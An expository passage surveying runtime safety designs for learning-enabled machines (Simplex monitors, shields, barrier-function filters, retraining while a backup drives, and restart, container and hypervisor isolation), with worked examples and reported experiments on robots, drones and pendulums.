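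Simplex remains the standard recommendation. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a research agenda for machines that contain very large learned models, such as those that process both images and language. They argue that such a model should not be the trusted core of the system, and that formal proof should concentrate on the parts for which someone can define and check correctness. In their proposal, a Simplex layer enforces the constraints supplied by verification while the machine runs, and testing sets the monitor's thresholds. The agenda shows what 14 specialists recommend, but the case for the recommendation still depends on work like that of Jäger and Maderbacher and their colleagues.

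### When the model of the machine is wrong

Critics of the approach can start with the model, because both the recoverable set and the monitor's predictions come from it. Suppose the system in the worked example really drifts 20% faster than the designer believed, so that

x′ = 1.2x + u

The backup can now recover only from |x| < 0.83. If the monitor still switches at 0.81, the system can reach 1.02 by the next check, where the backup cannot recover it. The system then fails even though every component worked as designed.

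The F1/10 car shows that such errors are ordinary. Musau and colleagues had to fit their model's constants separately for the simulator and the real car, and one that governs acceleration was 1.96 for the simulator and 2.98 for the car. Friction also worked differently in the simulator, so the one-second look-ahead was too short there.

The direct solution is to prove the backup safe for a range of models. If the designer knows only that the drift factor lies between 1 and 1.2, a monitor that switches at 0.64 is safe for every value in that range. The uncertainty reduces the policy's working range by about a fifth. A simple backup makes such a proof easier, since a designer who wants to cover dry, wet and icy roads has to repeat it only for a small controller.

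Another approach is to update the model during the drive. *SL1-Simplex* (2020) describes a speed controller for self-driving cars that combines an adaptive backup with a program that learns a new vehicle model when the car enters unforeseen conditions. This should help on a long stretch of snow, but it helps less on the first patch of ice, because the monitor may have to act before the program has enough data from the ice to correct the model.

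I think the objection refutes any claim of unconditional safety but does little to favour the alternatives. A multi-step proof about the policy needs the same kind of model and has to cover a far more complicated controller. Voting needs no model but offers no comparable guarantee.

### When the recoverable set is very small

A small certified set can make the policy useless. If the certified set were |x| < 0.7 instead of the true |x| < 1, the monitor in the worked example would have to switch at 0.54 instead of 0.81. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) warns that overly defensive switching leaves the high-performance controller unused. The reinforcement-learning network on the F1/10 car was nearly unused at the highest speed, where it was in charge 9% of the time.

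Part of the loss comes from the analysis, and better analysis can recover it. Jäger and colleagues replace a single ellipsoid with a set that fits the current conditions, and Maderbacher and colleagues extend the set where the policy needs it. On the F1/10 car, much of the loss came from assuming that the steering angle stays fixed for a whole second. Most of the laboratory track was less than one metre wide, and its widest point was only slightly over two metres, so holding almost any angle for a second would steer the car toward a wall. Musau and colleagues suggest letting the predicted steering respond to the predicted position. For the camera-driven network, this would require generating the images the camera would capture along the predicted path, which they don't know how to do usefully.

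The rest of the loss comes from physical limits. In the worked example, the set |x| < 1 is already the largest any controller could achieve. Designers can still check more often, which moves the threshold towards 1, or install a stronger motor. They can also use a more capable backup, but the backup is meant to be simple enough to verify. Racing is difficult because a fast lap takes the car close to the limit of its grip, and the policy can stay in control there only if the backup can also drive near that limit. The Simplex argument is strongest where the policy's advantage lies in comfort, efficiency or route choice, well inside the region that a simple controller can manage.

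### When there is no safe state to fall back to

Stopping is a good backup for some machines. Crenshaw found that model cars in her university's laboratory were colliding because the tracking system sometimes got their positions wrong. Part of her Simplex solution was to halt cars whose location was uncertain. But an aircraft can't halt in the air, and a car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway may be hit from behind.

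Sha and colleagues' 1995 design already included a safety controller specifically for equipment that does not fail safely when its software stops. The recoverable set only needs to be one that the backup can keep the machine in, even if the machine can't come to rest there. For the 777's secondary controller, that means continuing to fly. This requires a more capable backup, because it has to operate the machine for as long as necessary. For an aircraft, that eventually includes landing, since fuel is limited.

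Traffic is a more serious problem because other people can take a car out of its recoverable set. In the earlier braking example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needed a gap of at least 50 metres behind one travelling at 20. If the slower car cuts in only 20 metres ahead, the faster one leaves the recoverable set of a backup that only brakes, even though its policy and monitor have both worked correctly.

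If the monitor included every possible cut-in among the states that might come next, it would have to keep the car a safe distance from every vehicle in the neighbouring lanes, which is rarely possible in ordinary traffic. The designer therefore has to assume some limit on what other drivers do, for example that they never cut in closer than a certain distance. The guarantee holds as long as they stay within that limit.

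## The case for smaller corrections and for learning from them

Even where its guarantee holds, a Simplex monitor switches from the policy to a backup controller after one bad command. The backup then stays in control until the machine is well inside the safe region. The policy may have been wrong for only a tenth of a second, but the machine loses the policy's better performance for the whole recovery.

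In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) also criticize the original Simplex designs for leaving the backup in control until a person switches the policy back on. They further object that the policy learns nothing from the episode, so it will make the same mistake the next time the same situation arises.

The complaint about permanent takeovers is partly out of date, since the F1/10 car's monitor and several others return control automatically. But learning from takeovers matters more when control returns automatically, because an unchanged policy can lose and regain control over and over. Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021) at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) raise a related concern in *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems*. They describe a verified fallback controller that the laboratory built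 to prevent collisions, and warn that such a fallback and the primary controller can interfere with each other and delay progress towards the goal.

Designers have tried two remedies, often together. A shield or safety filter changes only unsafe actions and otherwise leaves the policy in control. Retraining uses the corrections as training data so that the policy needs fewer of them.

### A shield on a grid

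Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced shields for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). The designer writes a safety rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time such as "always", "never" and "until". A program computes which actions make it possible to keep the rule forever.

A robot on a grid of twelve cells can move one cell up, down, left or right, but a conveyor carries it one cell to the right whatever it commands.

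| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | floor | floor | floor | floor |
| B | floor | conveyor | conveyor | hole |
| C | floor | floor | floor | goal |

The rule is "always not in the hole". The program finds the safe cells by elimination:

1. It starts with the eleven cells that do not break the rule, which are all except B4.
2. It removes any cell from which no action leads to another cell in the set. The conveyor at B3 leads straight to the hole, so B3 goes.
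3. It repeats the check. The conveyor at B2 leads to B3, so B2 goes too.
4. The next round removes nothing, because each of the nine remaining cells has a move to another of the nine.

The shield allows an action only if it leads to one of these nine cells. In B1 it therefore blocks "right", although B2 is not a hole and the robot would not fall for another two steps. A one-step lookahead would have allowed the move. The nine cells correspond to the recoverable set of a Simplex system, except that no particular backup controller defines them.

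The shield can give the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from, or it can let the policy choose and replace any forbidden action. With the second kind, if the policy commands "up" in C2, where that action is forbidden, the shield might move the robot right instead, and the policy chooses again at the next step.

Temporal logic can also express rules that depend on the past. Suppose the robot can pick up a glass in A1 and must then stay out of A3 until it has put the glass down in B1. The program also tracks whether the robot is carrying the glass, which doubles the twelve cells to 24 combinations, and runs the same elimination. The shield then blocks "right" in A2 only while the robot has the glass. If an action can have several outcomes, as on a slippery floor, the program keeps it only if every outcome stays in the set.

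The grid is also the method's main limitation. Phan and colleagues point out that the method suits machines with a finite number of states and actions, and that any other machine needs a finite approximation. Dividing just six measurements into 100 steps each gives 10¹² states. Coarser steps make the calculation feasible, but the shield must then treat every position within a cell as the worst one.

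### Filters based on barrier functions

A barrier function, which can prove that a finished policy stays in a safe region, can also limit a policy's commands while it runs. This needs no grid. The one-variable system from the Simplex example shows how it works. The system moves according to x′ = x + u, the command u lies between −1 and 1, and no controller can recover it once |x| exceeds 1. Let

h = 1 − x²

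so that h is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter requires that

h′ ≥ −h

where h′ is the rate at which h changes. The closer the system gets to the edge, the more slowly h may fall, so h never reaches zero. Since h′ = −2x(x + u), the condition for positive x becomes

u ≤ (1 − 3x²) / 2x

The filter passes on the policy's command if it satisfies this condition and otherwise replaces it with the nearest command that does. The table compares the filter with a Simplex monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds, both with a faulty policy stuck at u = 1.

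| x | Command after the filter | Command under Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 (unchanged) | 1 (unchanged) |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 (unchanged) |
| 0.70 | −0.34 | 1 (unchanged) |
| 0.85 | −0.69 | −1 (backup) |
| 0.95 | −0.90 | −1 (backup) |

At x = 0.85 the filter's correction is smaller than Simplex's, as the filter's supporters claim. If the policy had already been steering back with u = −0.8, the filter would have changed nothing. But the filter starts to intervene at x = 0.33, while the Simplex monitor does not intervene until x = 0.81, so the filter's corrections can be more frequent as well as smaller.

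The designer can adjust this by requiring h′ ≥ −αh with a different positive α. The filter starts to limit a full command at x = α/(α + 2), which is 0.33 for α = 1 and 0.8 for α = 8. A larger α restricts the policy less in the middle of the region but requires sharper corrections near the edge.

A machine with several commands has many permitted combinations of them, so the filter chooses the combination closest to the policy's output. At every step, it minimises the squared difference between its command and the policy's, subject to the barrier condition.

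### Why a real filter needs a margin

The argument that h never reaches zero assumes that the filter acts continuously. A real filter sets a command and holds it until the next step, while x keeps changing. Suppose it acts only every half second. At x = 0.33 the condition with α = 1 still allows u = 1, but holding that command soon violates the condition, and by the next step x is about 1.2 and the system can no longer be recovered.

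With a step of 0.1 seconds, α = 1 leaves enough margin, but α = 20 does not. At x = 0.9, a filter with α = 20 passes a full command, and x reaches 1.10 before the filter can act again. The largest safe value is about 8.5, for which the filter starts to limit a full command at 0.81, the same point at which the Simplex monitor switches. The thresholds match because neither method can allow the worst command where one step of it would leave the system unrecoverable.

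Real machines need a still larger margin because delays add up before a correction takes effect. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) lists delays from computing, communication, sampling and the motors' response. Its safeguard therefore steps in at an inner boundary, which leaves the correction time to work before the machine reaches the true limit.

### Limits taken from a proof

The permitted actions can also come from a mathematical proof about the machine. Fulton and Platzer describe one such method, Justified Speculative Control, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*. They use a theorem prover to verify a controller that allows several actions at each moment without choosing among them. A second tool turns the proof into two checks that run while the machine operates. The controller monitor tests whether a proposed action is allowed, and the model monitor tests whether the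 machine's last movement matched the equations in the proof.

Their example is cruise control. The following car may always drop back from the leader. It may speed up towards the leader for the next T seconds only if, at the end of that time, it could still stop closing before the gap runs out:

gap after T ≥ (closing speed after T)² / 2A

where A is the rate at which the car can reduce its closing speed. Suppose the car is closing at 4 metres per second, can gain or lose 2 metres per second each second, and decides once a second. If it speeds up, it will be closing at 6 metres per second with 5 metres less gap, and it will need another 9 metres to stop closing. The monitor therefore permits the action only if the gap is at least 14 metres.

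As long as the model fits, the learning program may try any action on the permitted list. The theorem covers every learning algorithm, both during and after training. Fulton and Platzer tested the method with a basic learning algorithm in a simple simulator. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the resulting policies from 12,848 starting states.

| Training method | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Kept a steady distance |
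|---|---|---|---|
| With the proven limits | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without them | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The limits prevented every crash, as the theorem guaranteed, but the resulting policy still lost the leading car from 96% of the starting states. The proof shows that the permitted actions are safe. The learning algorithm still has to find the useful ones, which this simple algorithm mostly failed to do.

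If the model monitor detects a mismatch, the method stops limiting the learner to actions listed as safe. Fulton and Platzer reason that the list is unjustified once the model behind it has proved wrong. They tested this by making the gap suddenly shrink by two units with a 5% probability. The policy trained with the limits then crashed from 5 starting states, compared with 10,561 for ordinary learning. In a further comparison with the probability raised to 50%, the method had 41 crashes, while a variant that rewarded the learner for returning to states where the model holds had 34.

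These are good results for occasional small disturbances. On an icy road, however, the model could be wrong at every step, and the learner would have no limits. Switching to a cautious backup would be a more natural response to a detected mismatch, even without a proof that the backup will succeed.

The APL project, called Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning, corrected the policy itself instead of its actions. The team translated small networks into logical constraints that a solver could check. Kouskoulas and colleagues report that they verified a network trained by reinforcement learning to avoid other aircraft while straying as little as possible from its route. They shortened the proof by using "safeability", roughly whether a later manoeuvre can still prevent a collision, to reduce the range of inputs they had to check. They also found a way for a solver to adjust a network's weights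 until the network gives the required outputs for certain inputs.

A repair of this kind lasts, so the aircraft needs no filter to repeat the correction. But if the aircraft responds differently from the model, the network keeps running without a valid guarantee unless a separate monitor detects the difference.

### Retraining while the backup drives

Phan and colleagues keep the monitor and backup of Simplex and improve the policy while the backup is in control. During this time, the policy continues to propose actions, but the machine does not carry them out. Instead, a program simulates each proposed action one step ahead and records the result, adding a large penalty if the action would have taken the machine out of the recoverable set. The training program then uses these records to update the policy.

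The records never include the backup's own actions. Phan and colleagues expected a policy trained on those actions to imitate the cautious backup controller and lose the performance that justified using a policy.

The monitor can return control to the retrained policy if a simulation of the policy's next several steps shows that the monitor would not have to intervene, or it can wait until the machine is far enough from the switching boundary.

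Phan and colleagues ran their main test on a simulated rover that has to reach a target among twelve obstacles. When the backup takes over, it brakes, turns the rover to a random safe heading and moves off again. The backup intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs and drove for a total of 70,974 steps, each of which produced one update to the policy. They then ran four versions of the policy without the backup, each from the same 1,000 starting positions.

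| Updates | Unrecoverable action | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than 3 million further steps of ordinary training did. A likely reason is that they concentrated on situations where this policy got into trouble, which ordinary training seldom reaches. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the table shows improvement on only one course.

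The other large case study was an artificial pancreas, which controls a diabetic patient's blood sugar by giving insulin. No controller can remove an excessive dose, so the backup can only switch the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately stopped the policy's training early. It triggered the backup in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the next 10,000. In a separate test from 1,000 starting states, the original policy always reached an unrecoverable state and the retrained one never did. The difference is this large partly because the original policy was poor.

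### Students and teachers

Sha later worked with a group that made learning part of Simplex. In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024) call the policy the student and the backup the teacher. When the student brings the machine near the edge of the safe region, the teacher takes over for a set number of steps, and its actions replace the student's in the training data for those steps. By the end of this period, the machine is far enough inside the region for the student to resume learning. The two controllers always run in parallel, so the teacher's command is available immediately.

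The group then addressed a weakness in the teacher, whose fixed model can be wrong on ice or rough ground. In *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (Cai, Mao and colleagues, 2025), the teacher builds a new linear model from the latest sensor readings whenever it takes over. It immediately computes a controller for that model and steers the robot towards a point much nearer the centre of the safe region. The guarantee requires the teacher to keep the robot within its limits, use only commands the motors can deliver, and return it to the student's region by the end of the period. If the teacher cannot return the robot to that region, the teacher stays in control and the student stops improving, so the problem of permanent takeover returns.

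Cai and colleagues tried this on a simulated four-legged robot that had to pass four waypoints on rough ground with trees and loose stones. After 4,500 training episodes, the student and teacher together needed 45 seconds and 22,300 joules. The teacher alone needed 59 seconds and 29,300 joules, so learning saved about a quarter of the time and energy. After only 1,500 episodes, the combined system had hit an obstacle. The guarantee did not rule this out, because it covered the robot's forward speed and body height, which help prevent falls but not collisions.

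Mao and colleagues applied the method to a physical robot indoors. Their student learns from two separate stores of data, one with its own actions and one with the teacher's. It trains on more of the teacher's recoveries when it is closer to needing one. This closeness is measured by V, which is 0 at the centre of the safe region and 1 near its edge. With the simplest settings, a training batch of 5 examples includes 5V from the teacher, rounded up, so V = 0.5 gives 3 and V = 1 gives all 5.

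Mao and colleagues first trained policies in simulation at 0.6 metres per second and then ran the robot at 0.35. A policy from an earlier safe-learning method left the safe limits on the real robot, although its training had included random delays and friction. It still did so when it continued to learn on the robot. With the teacher, the robot stayed within the limits. When they switched the teacher off in the twentieth episode, after about 300 seconds of running, the student walked safely on its own.

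They also kicked the robot, pushed it sideways, dropped a load of about 4 pounds on its back and disturbed the student's commands at random. The robot stayed safe in all three combinations of disturbances they tried. These demonstrations show that the method can run on real hardware and withstand such disturbances, but they are too few to estimate a failure rate from.

Mao and colleagues also compared their system with others in a simulated landscape with hidden ice. Their robot passed all four waypoints, while the one using the Neural Simplex design hit an obstacle after passing two. This is weak evidence for a ranking because they report only one outcome for each method and set up the test themselves.

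The claim that this design assures safety against "unknown unknowns" is too strong. The proof assumes that the difference between the teacher's model and the real machine stays below a fixed bound. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may exceed the bound in a snow squall or a disaster area, and they add a program that estimates it during the run and compensates for it. That should help with moderate surprises, but the guarantee still doesn't apply if a surprise pushes the difference past the bound.

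The most recent design in this line, CogRun, runs entirely on a computer that the robot carries, to avoid the wireless link to more powerful machines that earlier designs needed. Cai, Mao and Lebiere (2026), in *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments*, tested it on a four-legged robot in real forests and on a simulated off-road vehicle. Its learner issues 20 commands a second, and its non-learning safety controller issues 200.

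CogRun also makes the switch between the policy and the safety controller gradual. As the robot approaches its limits, CogRun mixes the policy's command with an average of the safety controller's past commands in similar situations, and the weight of this average rises to 100%. The mixture should produce smoother movements, but it has not been proven safe, and, as with voting, an average of two sensible recoveries can be a bad one. The safety controller takes over fully only after the state has left the safety set. Real-DRL's inner boundary is a sounder choice, since a verified controller can do little about a limit that the robot has already crossed.

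### Several backups instead of one

Designers can also reduce interference by enlarging the region in which the policy may act. Suppose the one-variable system has two weak backups. One can command anything from −0.5 to 1, so it can recover from any x between −1 and 0.5. The other can command anything from −1 to 0.5, so it can recover from any x between −0.5 and 1. A monitor with only one of these backups has to restrict the policy on one side, but a monitor with both can let the policy use the whole range from −1 to 1, because at least one backup can recover the system from every point in it.

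Jäger and colleagues applied this idea to their path-following robot, which must stay within 1 metre of its path. They analysed 24 settings of one simple controller and kept two, which drive the robot at 1 and 1.5 metres per second. The slower controller can recover the robot from more states but takes longer. The monitor leaves the policy in control as long as at least one of the two controllers could still recover the robot. A recovery can start with the slower controller and switch to the faster one as soon as the robot's state is within the faster one's certified region.

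They compared the designs in 1,000 simulated runs each, during which the main controller's steering was reversed for three seconds.

| Backups | Average distance from path at takeover | Average recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Slower only | 0.41 m | 2.8 s |
| Faster only | 0.39 m | 2.3 s |
| Both | 0.44 m | 2.5 s |

The policy gained a few centimetres of freedom, and every run stayed within the limit. In the idealised simulation, the monitor had to predict only one control period ahead, or 0.05 seconds. On the real robot, that was too short for every design, and the robot strayed several metres from its path. When the monitor predicted half a second ahead, each backup alone kept the robot within 1 metre of its path, but the two together broke the limit 3 times in 43 interventions, when the system switched straight to the faster controller. Predicting 0.75 seconds ahead prevented all violations.

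The model had left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. A longer prediction compensated for them, but Jäger and colleagues found the right length by trial and error, so the proof alone does not show that this length is enough. Each extra backup also adds switches that can go wrong in this way. In three runs on an urban track, with a learned controller in charge and a prediction of 0.6 seconds, the robot averaged one brief intervention per run and stayed within 0.42 metres of its path.

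### Chattering and the cost of optimisation

Jäger and colleagues prefer Simplex to filters partly because of chattering. Near the edge of the safe region, small fluctuations can rapidly switch a filter's limit on and off, which makes the commands jump and wears out the motors.

The one-variable example suggests that the amount of chattering depends heavily on tuning. If the reading of x flickers between 0.84 and 0.86, the highest permitted command moves by 0.04 with α = 1 and by 0.21 with α = 8. A Simplex monitor without a margin for returning control would do worse, since its command could jump between 1 and −1. Both methods need some protection against noise, so chattering is a poor reason to choose one over the other.

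The optimisation is a more serious difficulty. If the commands enter the model linearly, finding the nearest permitted command is a quadratic program, which computers usually solve quickly. Otherwise, the problem can have many local solutions, and Jäger and colleagues note that it is then hard to guarantee an answer before the deadline. Their monitor avoids the problem by looking up stored regions.

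Sometimes no permitted command exists. Suppose the motor in the one-variable system can deliver only commands between −0.5 and 0.5. At x = 0.85 the filter still requires a command of −0.69 or less, so the optimisation has no solution. The choice of h is wrong, because with the weaker motor no controller can recover from beyond 0.5. The designer should have used h = 0.25 − x². Finding a valid h for a complicated machine is as hard as finding its recoverable set, and Jäger and colleagues describe it as an open problem. A filter that may fail to find a command also needs a backup controller to take over, so in practice the two approaches should be combined.

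### A policy that relies on its shield

A shield can prevent a policy from learning from its own mistakes. Phan and colleagues trained policies to balance a pendulum, using two algorithms and a million steps per policy. In one version, the shield replaced every unrecoverable action with the backup's action, and the policy learned from the replacement. In the other, the policy learned from its own unrecoverable action and a penalty, and the backup then ended the run safely.

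The finished policies were tested without any protection from 1,000 starting states. Those trained with the filter took an unrecoverable action in every run, after about 15 steps on average. Those trained with penalties completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps. Policies trained with a filter that substituted random safe actions for the backup's also failed in every run. Training with the filter never penalised the policies for proposing unsafe actions, so it did little to discourage them.

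This does no harm while the filter works. But if the filter crashes or receives a false reading, the system relies on a policy that never had to learn to act safely on its own. A simple remedy is to keep the filter during training and penalise the policy for the unsafe actions it proposes, even when the filter corrects them.

The student-teacher results seem to conflict with this finding, because those students learn from their teachers' actions and one walked safely without its teacher after 20 episodes. The difference may arise because Mao and colleagues also train the student on its own actions, including those that led to the inner boundary. Nobody has yet compared the two training methods on the same robot with the protection switched off at the end.

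### Retraining and old test results

When a policy learns while it runs, every update makes its earlier test results out of date. Cao and colleagues accept that a policy that keeps learning cannot be fully verified and can have software faults. Updates do not always improve the policy. In the rover experiment, the number of runs that timed out rose from 35 to 50 before it fell to 22. Kouskoulas and colleagues warn of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while it learns new ones. A car that adapts to snow all winter might become worse at driving on dry roads.

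Supporters of runtime learning can reply that a proof about the backup and the monitor holds for any policy, even one that changes every second. This is a good answer for the designs built on Simplex and for Justified Speculative Control. It does not help the APL approach, where the proof is about the network itself, so each update requires a new proof.

The answer also applies only to properties that are guaranteed. The simulated four-legged robot had guaranteed limits on its speed and height, but avoiding trees depended partly on the learned policy. Tests were the only evidence that the robot would avoid them, and every update to the policy made those tests out of date.

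Learning on board also puts the training program into the machine, along with faults that can corrupt rewards or episode endings without producing an error message. A developer can avoid much of this by recording the corrections on the road, retraining a copy of the policy elsewhere and releasing it only after it has passed all the old tests. Adaptation is slower this way. A fleet of cars can wait a few weeks for an update, but a robot alone in a forest without a radio link, like the one Cai and colleagues built CogRun for, has to adapt on the spot or manage with the policy it has.

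## Does the protection survive crashes and late outputs?

A robot that runs everything on one onboard computer saves weight and needs no radio link, but its policy and its safeguard then share an operating system. The operating system decides which program runs next, allots memory and passes commands to the motors. If its core, the kernel, crashes, the policy, the monitor and the backup all stop, so even a monitor with error-free code can't call the backup.

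*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects a machine only from faults in the complex controller. It does not cover a crash of the shared operating system, which is a common-mode failure.

A crash may leave little time to recover, as the one-variable system from the Simplex example, x′ = x + u, shows. Suppose the system is exactly on target, at x = 0, when the computer crashes, and the motor keeps applying the last command, u = 1. Then x = e^t − 1, which reaches 1, the edge of the recoverable set, after 0.69 seconds.

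### A second computer or a fast restart

The most direct remedy is to run the backup on separate hardware. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) took this approach in *The System-Level Simplex Architecture for Improved Real-Time Embedded System Safety*. A crash of the policy's operating system cannot stop a backup that runs on another processor. Motor commands have to pass through the safeguard's side, or the faulty computer could keep sending its own. A second computer also protects against a failed chip on the policy's side, but not against the failure of a power supply or sensor that both computers share. It also adds size, weight and power consumption, often more than a small machine can accommodate.

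Abdi and colleagues use one processor. When a critical task is late, the whole computer reboots and reloads its software from read-only memory. If the reboot is fast enough, the machine that the computer controls never goes without a command it needs.

In each cycle, the backup runs first and places its command in the motor's buffer. The policy runs second and the monitor last. The policy's command replaces the backup's only if it passes the monitor's check, so a crash after the backup has written its command leaves a safe command in place.

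To detect a crash, each critical task records when it finished, in memory that survives a reboot. A checking program compares this record with the task's deadline. If the task is done, the program resets a watchdog, a hardware timer that reboots the computer when it runs out. If the task is late or the checking program has stopped, the watchdog runs out. After the reboot, a start-up program uses the records and an external clock to work out which tasks to run again.

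For a computer with a single critical task, the condition for a safe restart is roughly

C + r + C ≤ D

where C is the longest the task can take, r is the restart time and D is the deadline. The task may crash just before it finishes, so the computer must have time to reboot and do the work again. If a car's backup needs 5 milliseconds and has a deadline of 100, the restart must take no more than 90.

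Running several tasks makes this harder because a restart loses the work of every unfinished task. Abdi and colleagues give an example with three tasks, which need 1, 2 and 4 units of processor time in every 3, 8 and 22 units respectively. Without a restart, the third task finishes at time 12. If a restart that takes no time interrupts all three just before time 10, the third task still has one unit of work left at time 22.

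Their general condition therefore requires that every critical task, or its repeat, meet its deadline whenever a restart occurs, and that all tasks, critical or not, meet their deadlines when no restart occurs.

The guarantee also assumes that a fault may stop the backup or the monitor from producing output but can't change that output, and that sensor readings stay correct. Restarts must also be more than one full cycle of the critical tasks' schedule apart. Many real bugs would violate this last condition. For example, if a particular sensor reading crashes a driver, and the sensor still gives that reading after the reboot, the computer will crash again at once.

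### Containers and hypervisors

Designers can also divide one computer into separate parts. A Linux container is a group of programs with its own view of the system and limits on the resources it can use. In *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2018) put a quadcopter's complex flight controller in a container and left the safety controller and the monitor outside. The container had one of the four processor cores, and programs inside it could not raise their own priority. A kernel module, MemGuard, limited how fast that core could access memory.

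They then attacked the drone in flight from inside the container. With MemGuard off, a program that flooded the memory with requests made the drone drift and crash. That program was the only one in the container, so the controller outside the container must have been flying the drone. The controller had its own cores and a higher priority, but it still failed because programs on different cores compete for memory. With MemGuard on, the drone wobbled and then steadied.

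The switch to the safety controller worked in two other attacks. In one, the experimenters shut down the complex controller, and the monitor detected that its commands had stopped. In the other, a flood of network packets made the drone fly in widening circles until its tilt error passed a limit and triggered the switch.

Running a container takes little processor time. With one container on the drone's computer, the processor cores were idle 95% to 99% of the time, almost the same as without one. With a virtual machine, a simulated computer that has its own operating system, idle time fell to between 77% and 86%. The comparison probably overstates how much processor time virtual machines need, because this one also emulated a different type of processor.

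Containers share the host's kernel, so if a bug in a container's programs crashes the kernel, the safety controller stops too. Chen and colleagues exclude software bugs from the faults they consider and assume that the host runs a verified operating system. Their prototype ran on ordinary Linux because they knew of no autopilot hardware that supported a verified system.

A hypervisor is a small program that runs directly on the hardware and divides it among several virtual machines, each with its own kernel. If Linux crashes in one, the operating system in another can keep running. In *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*, Biondi, Nesti and colleagues propose running the neural networks under Linux in one virtual machine, and the backup and the monitor under a real-time operating system in a second. Only the second machine can command the motors. A watchdog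 detects late or missing outputs from the networks, and a health monitor in the hypervisor detects crashes on the Linux side. Only the hypervisor and the second machine need certification.

The table compares the remedies, assuming that each works as designed.

| Fault | Separate computer | Timed restart | Container | Hypervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy program crashes or hangs | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
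| Policy's operating system crashes | Covered | Covered if the restart is fast enough | Not covered | Covered |
| The same crash recurs after every reboot | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Policy's processor chip fails | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Shared sensor gives a false reading | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Hypervisors and restarts work well together because a backup in its own virtual machine can stay in control while the policy's side reboots. The reboot can then take as long as the backup can keep the machine safe, instead of having to finish within one control cycle.

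### The Sant'Anna experiments

The 2026 journal version of *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* describes two machines that researchers at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa built on this plan. In each, a hypervisor named CLARE divides one chip into a "rich" domain for the neural network and a "safe" domain for the sensors, motors, monitor and backup.

The first machine is a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a rod swings freely at the arm's end. The controller must keep the rod upright. The network runs under Linux on three processor cores, and the safe domain runs a small real-time operating system on the fourth. Every 4 milliseconds, the safe domain reads the two angles, sends the state to Linux and collects the network's latest command. The network has no direct access to the motor. The monitor, which runs every 2 milliseconds, checks whether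 new commands are arriving and whether the backup could still recover the rod.

For the second check, the monitor uses an ellipsoid, as in the lane-keeping example. It computes V = xᵀPx from the two angles and their speeds, where P was computed by an optimisation program to make the ellipsoid as large as possible. The backup takes over when V reaches 1, and the network regains control only when V falls below 0.1. Since V grows with the square of the distance from the target, the backup has to bring the state to within about 32% of the distance from the target to the edge, in every direction. Because the state has four variables, the region where the network can regain control has only 1% of the ellipsoid's volume. This wide margin keeps the backup in control for a long time after each takeover.

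In one demonstration, the researchers pushed the pendulum hard. The network drove it towards instability, the backup took over and steadied it, and the network then resumed control.

The monitor does not fully meet the conditions of the Simplex proof, because it tests the current state instead of predicting the next one. The researchers acknowledge this. They left out the prediction because time and computing resources were limited and because the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable set. They report that no command in their experiments moved the rod into a state from which it could not recover.

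The omission is probably minor at this speed. In the one-variable system, a monitor that checks every 4 milliseconds must switch at 0.992 instead of 1, and an ellipsoid with some safety margin would cover the difference. But the researchers did not measure the margin of their ellipsoid. They sampled states on its edge while varying the model's constants by 5%, and the backup recovered from all of them. They acknowledge that such sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

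The timing margin is much smaller. In 10,000 samples, the round trip from the safe domain to the network and back took between 0.289 and 3.976 milliseconds. The slowest was only 24 microseconds, or 0.6%, under the 4-millisecond limit, and later round trips could take longer. If the samples were independent, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 outputs in 10,000 are late. At 250 outputs a second, that could still mean a late output every 13 seconds on average.

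A late output harms performance more than safety here, because the monitor can switch to the backup. The monitor's own calculations took less than 4 microseconds. The main benefit of the design is that time-critical safety work does not wait for Linux.

The pendulum's network has a single hidden layer, and an evolutionary search set its 769 parameters, so it is not a product of deep reinforcement learning in the usual sense. In each of 250 generations, the search tested 50 networks in simulation, kept the better half and produced variations of them. The isolation works the same way for any network, but the result is weak evidence of how often a larger learned policy would need the backup.

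The second machine, a wheeled rover, did use a policy trained by reinforcement learning. It had to follow a corridor of about 20 metres with two turns, using the distances a laser scanner measured straight ahead and at 45 degrees to either side. The monitor used the same distances to place the rover in one of several zones. In the first zone, the rover could drive at up to 1.5 metres per second, and in the second at up to 1. In the third, it stopped and waited for a person to let it continue. The researchers set the zones by experiment because the wheels slipped too much on the floor for a simple braking calculation.

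The rover completed the corridor in normal running, and three harder tests also ended without a collision:

- The researchers commanded close to the top speed of about 3 metres per second towards a wall, and the zones slowed the rover to a stop in time.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, and the monitor ordered a stop within one scanner period of 100 milliseconds.
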